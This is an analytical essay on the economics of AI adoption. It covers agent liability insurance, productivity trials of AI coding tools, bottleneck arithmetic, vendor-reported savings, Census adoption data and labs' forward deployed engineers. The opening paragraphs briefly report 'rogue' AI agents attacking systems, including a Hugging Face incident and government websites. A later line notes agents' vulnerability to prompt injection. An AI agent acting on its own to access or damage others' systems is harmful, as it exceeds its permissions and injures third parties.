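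Both labs tightened their internal controls, and Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

Insurers reacted more visibly, some of them before the summer. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. The insurer Berkley went further and excluded claims arising from any use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. After the Hugging Face attack, cyber insurers had to consider whether software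 acting on its own counts as an attacker under their policies, and who is liable for what it does, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

Insurance protects the victim of a rogue agent better than the company that deployed it. Typical cyber policies pay for unauthorized access whoever or whatever is responsible, and few of them exclude AI so far, according to the law firm Stewarts in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). If a company's own agent damages somebody else's systems, its cyber policy won't automatically cover the liability, and its cover for professional errors generally requires someone to show that the company did something wrong. The company also can't expect a court to accept the defense that the agent acted on its own. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* argues that managers will have to explain why they gave the system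 its objective and its access, and advises companies to specify in their contracts which party pays.

Insurance would let a company replace the unknown D in the break-even rule with a known premium. Some insurers already run simulations to estimate how often a model makes errors before they offer a policy, which would also give customers an outside estimate of p. But little of this cover is available. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that no one offers the billions of dollars of cover the largest labs want. If a company's agents did a million jobs a year, with one uncaught failure in every thousand, and each failure cost $50,000 on average, the losses would use up a $50 million policy in a year.

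## Why do workplace productivity gains lag behind benchmark gains?

Benchmarks test a model on one task at a time, but a job also includes deciding what to do, checking the result and waiting for approval, and AI speeds up those parts much less. In a study of more than 100,000 developers, those who used every kind of AI coding tool made 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases. Outside programming, AI companies advertise savings of 45 minutes to about four hours per employee per week.

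By April 2026, one software company was spending about $10,000 a year per developer on tokens. That is a bargain if each extra code change is worth as much as the earlier ones, but the company only roughly breaks even if the extra changes turn into finished software as rarely as they did in the larger study.

### What happened when METR randomized AI use

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers. They submitted 246 tasks from mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

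The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Those models are far out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. But the study is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

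METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

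METR considers the new numbers unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away.

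The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI. Some ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions that deliberately favored AI, the estimate rose to a speedup of about 20%. That is much less than many users claim, but it applies to the tools of late 2025, and no correction can fully account for work that developers never submitted.

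### A company that set out to double its output

Trials like METR's are getting harder to run, so researchers increasingly study companies' own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on tokens.

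By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. Because some of the increase may have had causes other than AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then compared it with their colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who hadn't started yet, put the average effect at roughly 14% to 18%, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because it grows as people use the tools more. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using the tools and took about nine months to double from its original level.

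The chief technology officer's target was easy to game, since a developer could split one change into three, but developers don't seem to have done this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, both faster than pull requests overall. Developers also worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

He and his colleagues don't claim to know what the additional code was worth. They consider the company close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI before the study and paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted.

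### How much of the code becomes software?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development. They combined data on public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

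The effect shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and publishing a program:

| What they counted | Output after adopting all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three generations of AI coding tools are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Each raised output further, so the tools themselves got better.

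Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the additional software. They counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and measured use by ratings or downloads. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps has almost no users. Either the additional apps are worse, or people need more time to discover them.

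The effect on programmers as a whole is smaller still. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to the abstract published with their data, AI had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. That average presumably includes many people who used AI little or not at all, and most of the data must predate the best current agents.

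### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that writing code is 30% of the work in a project and AI makes it three times faster. The coding shrinks from 30% of the original time to 10%, while the other 70% takes as long as before. The project now takes 80% of its old time, so it is only 1.25 times faster. As a formula:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it becomes.

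| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Even if better models made coding instant, a team would still need time for the rest of the project. If AI triples the speed of each task it handles, doubling the speed of the whole project requires it to handle 75% of the work, including much of the planning, reviewing and coordinating.

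The 30% is only an example, but it fits the GitHub data. If releases rose 1.3-fold because coding became 2.8 times faster, judging by commits, coding was about 36% of the work. If coding became 17.3 times faster, judging by lines of code, it was about 24%.

Under the formula, writing more code can't make up for slow reviewing. Demirer and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other and is zero if neither can. They estimate 0.25, so if AI output became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human work.

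Anthropic may be the most extreme example. Its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to its share prospectus (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). METR estimated in October that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some gap is expected, because model progress also depends on computing power and experiments, but this one is large. Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind Claude Code and Claude Cowork, said that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

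### Has review become the bottleneck?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The company kept up by reviewing less closely and by using AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
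| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Review would have limited output much more if the company had kept its old standards. Open-source projects have relaxed theirs too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests get no explicit review before they are closed, and that those from outsiders go through faster than those from core members.

The company has seen no clear sign of harm so far. It didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. But these measures miss errors that surface later.

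### Is real code just messier?

Agents are less capable than their benchmark scores suggest, as the maintainers' reviews of AI-written changes showed. If one reason is that real code is messier than benchmark tasks, AI should help less with old, complicated code.

He and colleagues found that at the company with the doubling target, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer projects also use more modern programming languages, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to age.

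METR's second trial is weak evidence for the opposite. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and gained less than the returning developers. But the margins of error overlap, and the returning developers may have been better at using AI.

### Do people pick the easy work?

If employees give AI only the jobs it does well, savings on those jobs would be weak evidence of savings on the rest of their work. This selection probably inflates many of the impressive results for single tasks, but it lowered the measured savings in METR's trials because developers kept the jobs AI does well out of the study.

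At the company with the target, routine maintenance such as updating tests and documentation grew no faster than pull requests overall. If developers had mainly given AI the easy chores, maintenance should have grown fastest. On the app stores, the many new programs without users suggest that AI makes it easy to start projects of little value.

People may also choose different work once they have AI. Some of METR's developers said they now took on tasks that suited AI, so the time saved on a task no longer measures the value gained. In its May 2026 survey of AI users, METR asked about speed and value separately.

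### What vendors report

Most research on office work covers single tasks and early chatbots. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most studies of coding, customer support, consulting, writing and similar work found gains of 15% to 50%. The examples that vendors choose to publish show much smaller savings over a whole working week. The figures for PayPal, Legora and the International Rescue Committee come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Cabot Wealth. The Salesforce figures come from People Matters' *Salesforce claims Slack AI tools saved employees 3.8 million work hours annually*.

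| Customer | Reported saving | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal, sales staff | 45 minutes a week per person | 1.9% |
| Salesforce, more than 80,000 staff | 3.8 million hours a year, or at most 55 minutes a week each | 2.3% |
| International Rescue Committee, 300-person pilot | 464 hours a week, or about 1.5 hours each | 3.9% |
| Law firms using the legal software company Legora | 4.3 non-billable hours a week per lawyer | 11% |

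The best examples in the prospectus involve a single step or a single profession. The drugmaker Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the time to answer a certain kind of research question from two months to five minutes. If that question were one step in a ten-year project, answering it faster would shorten the project by less than 2%.

Salesforce reported that, with Claude Code, effective output per developer was 151% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and Anthropic used that figure in its filing. Effective output is a score from a machine learning model that rates the quality, complexity and effort of each code change. Salesforce also reported that developers merged 79% more pull requests and completed 50.8% more work items. The score could rise if AI wrote more elaborate code for the same job, so completed work items are probably a better guide to what Salesforce gained.

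Salesforce also reported 47% fewer customer-facing incidents per pull request. Since developers merged 79% more pull requests, incidents per developer fell by only about 5%. The Decoder notes that outsiders can't verify any of the company's figures.

A Salesforce team finished in 13 days a job it had expected to take 231 person-days, which the company calls 18 times faster. That figure is correct only if one person did all the work. If three people worked for the 13 days, the job took 39 person-days and the speedup was about sixfold.

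But the gap between code and finished work at Salesforce may be closing. Salesforce reported that by July, work items per developer were up 90.5% from a year earlier and pull requests 88.1%. Its managers traced the remaining delays to approval chains and teams waiting for each other, and are trying to remove both.

### Where do the saved hours go?

Saved time helps an employer only if someone uses it. Salesforce has kept its engineering staff at about 15,000 for nearly two years and says it has doubled the features it ships in that time, so the gain there has at least partly replaced hiring. The 3.8 million hours it claims to have saved would equal about 2,100 full-time jobs, yet the company is still hiring salespeople.

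An office worker who saves 45 minutes a week, probably a few minutes at a time, may answer more email or go home slightly earlier, neither of which increases revenue. The 4.3 hours the lawyers saved were non-billable, so their firms earn more only if the lawyers fill the time with work that clients will pay for. None of the published cases reports what people did with the hours they saved.

### What the statistics miss

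Some of the missing output may exist but be uncounted. Demirer and colleagues leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, a large part of the market that includes most of Anthropic's big customers. A company that moves an old system to a cheaper platform may save a lot of money without releasing anything new. Some of METR's developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Time per task doesn't measure these differences, whether AI made the work better or worse.

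Companies can also overstate output by counting the wrong thing. PayPal's head of developer platforms, Michelle Chance, told Cursor, which sells coding tools, that developers judged by their share of AI-written code would "just ask AI to write verbose functions". PayPal instead measures how often teams release new code and how often that code fails. Teams that use Cursor heavily now release code several times a day instead of once a week. However, this claim comes from an advertisement for Cursor, and the fastest teams may have adopted the tool first.

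### Why revenue rose anyway

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Buyers may be getting value that the studies don't measure, or they may be paying for trials they will later cut back.

The company that He and colleagues studied shows how both could be true. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is about $10,300 a year. If a developer costs $100,000 a year, the company needs a real gain of just over 10% to cover the tokens. The study's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. If the additional changes are as valuable as the rest, the company gets $46,000 of extra work per developer each year for $10,300.

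In the GitHub data, however, pull requests rose by 150% and releases by only 30%, a fifth as much. If the company's additional changes became finished software at the same rate, 46% more changes would mean about 9% more software, and the tokens would cost slightly more than they brought in. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a release can contain more than it used to, but it shows that spending may have little room to rise further without a matching gain in finished work.

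Developers' behavior suggests that they get a lot from AI. Some turned down $50 an hour from METR because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Interest is spreading beyond programmers. When PayPal quietly tested Claude Cowork, employees from every business unit asked for access, PayPal product director Jarred Keneally said in Anthropic's *Deploying Cowork across the Enterprise*.

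The same webinar supports the view that customers are paying for trials. Anthropic's presenter advised companies to justify the purchase by counting daily, weekly and monthly users. Those counts show that people like a tool but not that it pays for itself. In a poll, most of the audience seemed to be exploring Cowork or running a pilot, and only about 20% were extending it to several teams. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

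Some large customers have already begun to economize on AI. Accenture, a partner named in the prospectus, capped its own Claude spending at $29 per employee per month, though staff can spend more if they charge it to a specific budget. Salesforce removed all token limits in the spring, then taught its engineers to use fewer tokens. A setting that shortens an agent's working history cut Salesforce's engineering spending on tokens by 24.8%, and switching routine work to cheaper models saved $864,000 in the first week. At that rate, the switch would save about $3,000 per engineer over a year. Output kept rising by all three of Salesforce's measures, so customers can get more from AI while the labs earn less for each piece of work.

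The evidence favors the view that AI provides real value in programming, at least at current spending. If half of the world's professional developers each spent $10,300 a year on AI, the total would be about $107 billion to $188 billion a year. That would cover at least half of Anthropic's 2028 revenue target, but millions of developers at ordinary companies would have to spend as much as developers at a company that encouraged them to use AI and set no limits.

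AI is further from paying for itself in office work. If it saves 45 minutes a week for an employee who costs $100,000 a year, that time is worth about $156 a month, assuming none of it is wasted. That easily covers a $20 monthly subscription but not a $200 one, which would require saving almost an hour a week. For the labs to earn thousands of dollars a year from each office worker, AI would have to take over whole tasks, such as the expense claims in OSWorld 2.0.

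## How fast do organizations adopt AI, and can better models shorten the delay?

Companies often buy a new technology years before they reorganize enough to profit from it. In autumn 2026, about 23% of American firms used AI somewhere in their business, and if the recent trend continues, just under 60% will by the end of 2030. At that pace, new adopters alone can't bring in enough revenue to meet the labs' targets, so firms that already use AI have to spend much more on it. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Most of that growth seems to have come from programming, where companies had little to reorganize.

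### What a firm has to change

For a company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, buying the agent is only one step. The last column of this table is a judgment about how much of each step a more capable agent would spare the company.

| What has to change | For an agent that pays invoices | How much a better model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The agent needs the current supplier list, prices and contracts | Somewhat, because it can find duplicates and ask which price is current |
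| Permissions | Someone gives it a login and a spending limit | Little |
| Process design | The company replaces steps built around people, such as a second signature | A lot, if the agent can do the job the way a clerk does |
| Liability | Contracts and insurance settle who pays for a wrong payment | Little, except that fewer errors mean cheaper insurance |
| Staff roles | Clerks become checkers and handle the exceptions | Somewhat, because there is less to check |
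| Purchasing | Managers approve a bill that varies with use | Little |

Software companies had most of the safeguards for using coding agents before agents arrived. Open-source projects in particular have long accepted code from strangers, so they already had reviewers, automated tests, limited permissions and a record that lets them undo any change. They could handle an agent's code the same way.

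Few accounting departments are set up like that. *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models* (Nuthalapati, 2026) describes a typical company that lists the same customer three times under slightly different names, and where each department keeps its own version of the facts. The research firm Gartner predicts that through 2026 companies will abandon 60% of AI projects that lack suitable data. Nuthalapati's claim that AI can't spot such problems is too strong, since agents can compare records. But an agent that finds two prices for the same part still needs someone to tell it which one the company agreed to.

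### Why economists expect a delay

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout often required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still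 worked.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a broadly useful technology spend heavily on training and new processes, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firms benefit from that spending. After counting the spending of this kind that accompanied computers and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

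Under this theory, it is hard to learn anything from disappointing early results, because a technology that will bring gains later can look the same for years as one that never will.

### How many firms use AI now?

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated the average rate for each company size over the six surveys up to early October: 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 24% for every group below 50. Most American employers have fewer than ten workers, so the rate for all firms was probably about 23%.

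These figures can't be compared with older ones because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. Early in 2026, about 30% of the largest firms said yes to the broader question, but most of that increase probably came from the new wording. The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order.

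Other surveys find much wider use, including *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Firms using AI | How deeply they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | Executives themselves use it 1.5 hours a week on average |
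| McKinsey, August 2026 | Firms with more than $1 billion in revenue | Not comparable | 40% are extending agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 small-business owners who had taken its training program | 86% | 15% have fully integrated AI into their core operations |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, because Goldman surveyed owners who had sought out business training, and executives who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than most. But the Census rate counts a five-person plumbing firm the same as a bank. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

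Firms' use of AI has grown more than its effect on their profits. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier, even though more large firms had expanded their use of agents. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If firms everywhere gained that much, the extra output would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, and Anthropic's 2028 revenue target would equal about 12% of it.

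### Where the trend leads

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, with adoption rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. In the Census data, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which raised that ratio from 0.22 to 0.28, or about 46% a year. Among the largest firms, adoption rose from about 30% early in 2026 to 40.7% in early October, which raised the ratio from about 0.43 to 0.69.

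| End of year | All firms using AI | Firms with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | 45% |
| 2027 | 32% | 61% |
| 2028 | 41% | 76% |
| 2030 | Just under 60% | 92% |

The curve is based on only two points. Because the Census figures are rounded, the 2030 result for all firms could be anywhere from 49% to 70%. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If 40% never do, the same two points give about 49% in 2030.

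The curve also leaves out how much each firm spends, which matters far more for the labs' revenue. Between mid-2026 and mid-2028 the share of firms using AI would grow 1.7-fold, while Anthropic needs about 3.9 times its 2026 revenue. If its customers grew in line with the curve, each would have to spend 2.3 times as much. OpenAI's target for 2030 is 9.7 times its 2026 revenue, and the curve projects 2.5 times as many firms using AI by then, so spending per firm would have to rise almost fourfold.

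Signing up more very large companies would add little toward the revenue targets. Financial Express reports that more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. If the remaining 1,400 or so spent the current average of $2.2 million a year, they would add about $3 billion.

### Can a better model make up for an unprepared company?

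An agent has a capability surplus when it is better than a task requires. If an agent is barely good enough, the company has to split the job into suitable pieces, clean the data and assign someone to catch errors. An agent with a large surplus can handle a messy spreadsheet or an unclear request, as an experienced employee does, so the company can leave the job as it is.

A better agent can pay for itself sooner. Suppose a firm does 2,000 jobs a year, saves $100 on each by using an agent, and spends $400,000 on reorganizing first. It recovers the money in two years. If a better agent saves $200 per job and needs only $100,000 of reorganizing, the firm recovers the money in three months.

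In the most extreme version of this idea, a company hires an AI agent as it would a remote worker. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that adapting to weaker models would take companies so much work that agents able to work like remote employees might arrive before they finished. Revenue could then jump, because employers already know how to give a remote worker an email account, a manager and a list of tasks. Anthropic's share prospectus similarly calls AI systems that do complex work alongside people "Virtual Collaborators", according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

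Unlike electric motors, capable agents could also do some of the reorganizing. Claude's rewrite of Bun removed a technical obstacle that the team would otherwise have lived with for years. Agents could similarly merge customer lists or connect old programs.

The best evidence that firms can adopt AI quickly is that Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending ninefold in a year. This figure, Anthropic's net revenue retention, covers every customer who paid at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025, except people on its fixed-price Pro and Max plans (OnlyCFO, *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways*, 2026). Total revenue grew about 12-fold over the same year (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

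Together, these figures imply that about $10.5 billion to $12.7 billion of the $17 billion came from customers who were already paying a year before. The higher estimate assumes that all revenue in the third quarter of 2025 came from customers who count toward the measure, who would then account for 9/12, or 75%, of revenue a year later. The lower estimate, 62%, leaves out all subscriptions, which made up about 17% of revenue in 2025.

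Those customers also switch to better models quickly. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO. A company that already uses Claude evidently doesn't need years to adopt a new version.

But an average that large depends heavily on a few customers. The five biggest made up 21% of third-quarter revenue, and if all five were already customers a year earlier, they provided around 30% of the revenue from customers that old. Some large customers resell Claude in their own products, so part of their growth comes from adoption by their own customers. According to OnlyCFO, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue this year came from companies using Claude in ways that break its rules, mostly to train rival models.

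The spending is also concentrated in programming. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person on Anthropic's enterprise plan who doesn't write code. IT之家 reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users by spending pay about twenty times as much as users who don't code. That would be up to about $1,500 a month. At less than $75 a month each, Anthropic would need more than 111 million users who don't code to earn $100 billion a year from them.

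### Why better models may not be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and using those products, and they think people and institutions limit the last step. If they are right, faster progress in AI methods would do little to speed up adoption.

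Regulated work most clearly shows why better models may not shorten the delay. A hospital or a bank has to show that a system is safe and explain its decisions, and raising a model's accuracy from 95% to 99% doesn't remove that duty. Even a company without a regulator has to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and companies have further reason to wait while agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent that matches a remote worker's output still doesn't fit into existing contracts and employment law as the worker does, and it has no reputation to lose.

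A new employee picks up an office's unwritten knowledge over several months by asking colleagues and making mistakes. If agents could learn on the job this way, they would need months rather than decades to adapt to a workplace. So far they mostly rely on notes and instructions that someone has to maintain, and the benefit of a capability surplus depends a good deal on whether they become able to learn on the job.

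Rapid improvement in models can even add to the work of adopting them. According to Rijo, Anthropic's prospectus warns customers that the company may change usage limits and retire older models. A company that has tested an agent on thousands of invoices has to test it again when the model changes, which could now happen twice a year. At that pace, a bank that needs nine months to approve a model would always be using an old one.

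Anthropic shows how much AI a firm can use when few of these obstacles apply. Since April 2026, the monthly value of its own Claude use, at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly payroll, excluding stock, and that value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Rai. But Anthropic doesn't pay list prices, and it set up its work around Claude from the start.

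### The labs send their own engineers

OpenAI and Anthropic now place engineers inside customers' companies to build AI systems around each customer's work. These forward deployed engineers follow a model that the software company Palantir developed two decades ago. The two labs have about 800 of them, most hired within the past year (*Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, a Barron's article in Mint). Barron's counted them from LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions because neither lab publishes the number.

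In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate business to help companies adopt AI, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from 19 investors. Its engineers are supposed to "redesign organizational infrastructure", according to Advent International's *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence* (2026). By July it had bought two firms to staff the effort, the second of which was Northslope, according to Dina's *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent, Ode, has $1.5 billion in backing and about 160 engineers, according to Parekh's *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026).

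The risk team at the Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analyzing credit risk when one such engineer, from OpenAI, suggested a different design, in which some agents check the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The bank attributes the gain to the design rather than a newer model. One result in five was still wrong, so the bank presumably still needs people to check the results.

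AI labs can't send engineers to most of their customers. OpenAI sends teams of one to five people for a few months to several years. At that size, 800 engineers could serve 160 to 800 companies at once, which is fewer than 7% of the customers who spend over $100,000 with Anthropic alone. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and stays with one customer, the cost is about 14% of what the average large customer pays Anthropic, but three times what a customer at the $100,000 threshold pays.

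The labs are therefore training other firms' staff. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027, starting with people from consulting firms such as Accenture and Bain. OpenAI wants 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, though a certified consultant may have far less training than an engineer who spends a year inside a bank.

This spending suggests that the labs don't expect better models alone to win customers in time. The technology chief of OpenAI's deployment business said the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large. But the labs also have a competitive motive. Emma Rowand, an analyst at Activant Capital, told Barron's that they are fighting to get embedded in companies before models become interchangeable. Barron's credits the engineers with helping OpenAI's business revenue double in the third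 quarter, but the engineers OpenAI already had may have contributed more than the deployment company, which was still choosing its first customers after it bought Northslope in July.

### What would separate the two views

Spending by office workers who don't code is the most useful number to watch. If the $75 a month rises severalfold soon after a better model appears, including at companies that changed nothing else, the model caused the increase. If it rises only at companies where engineers have rebuilt the work, the reorganization caused it. Anthropic could publish this comparison from its billing records, but it hasn't.

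Comparing industries would also help show whether better models shorten the delay. As models improve, hospitals and banks should catch up with less regulated firms if limited capability is holding them back, but the gap in adoption should persist or widen if the cause is law and liability.

A third test is the time from a first trial to company-wide use. If companies that start in 2027 take as long as those that started in 2025, better models aren't shortening the delay. Anthropic reports that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, spread faster than Claude Code had at the same point after release. That suggests a shorter delay, but the comparison isn't fair because Cowork came out in January 2026 to a much larger group of existing Claude users.

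OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November fits the capability view. If customers were still finding uses for older models, one disappointing release shouldn't have stopped growth. Two months is too short a period to prove much, though.

New companies may also adopt AI faster than old ones can change. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and in the Census data firms with one to four employees use it slightly more than those with five to 19, perhaps because the smallest firms have almost no process to redesign. New factories with a motor on each machine took customers from older ones. If firms that start out with agents do the same, the labs' revenue could grow without the older firms reorganizing. But small firms don't spend much yet. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that in the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of the owners who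 use AI rely on free tools or pay less than $100 a month, though that figure may cover only rural owners.

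## Do the revenue targets depend on AI doing new research?

Slow adoption would matter less if the labs could earn money from research. They could sell discoveries, such as a new drug, or use AI to build better AI and sell that.

The revenue targets probably don't depend on selling discoveries. No lab is known to charge for them yet, and a drug candidate chosen in January 2027 would typically go on sale around 2038. Using AI to speed up AI research matters more to the targets, especially if agents are as far from reliable work as OpenAI's internal data suggest. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

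### Charging for a discovery

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's new business model*). IP is intellectual property, such as patents. On a podcast, she gave the example of a drugmaker that develops a successful medicine with OpenAI's tools and pays OpenAI a share of the sales (Dagens, *From subscriptions to royalties*).

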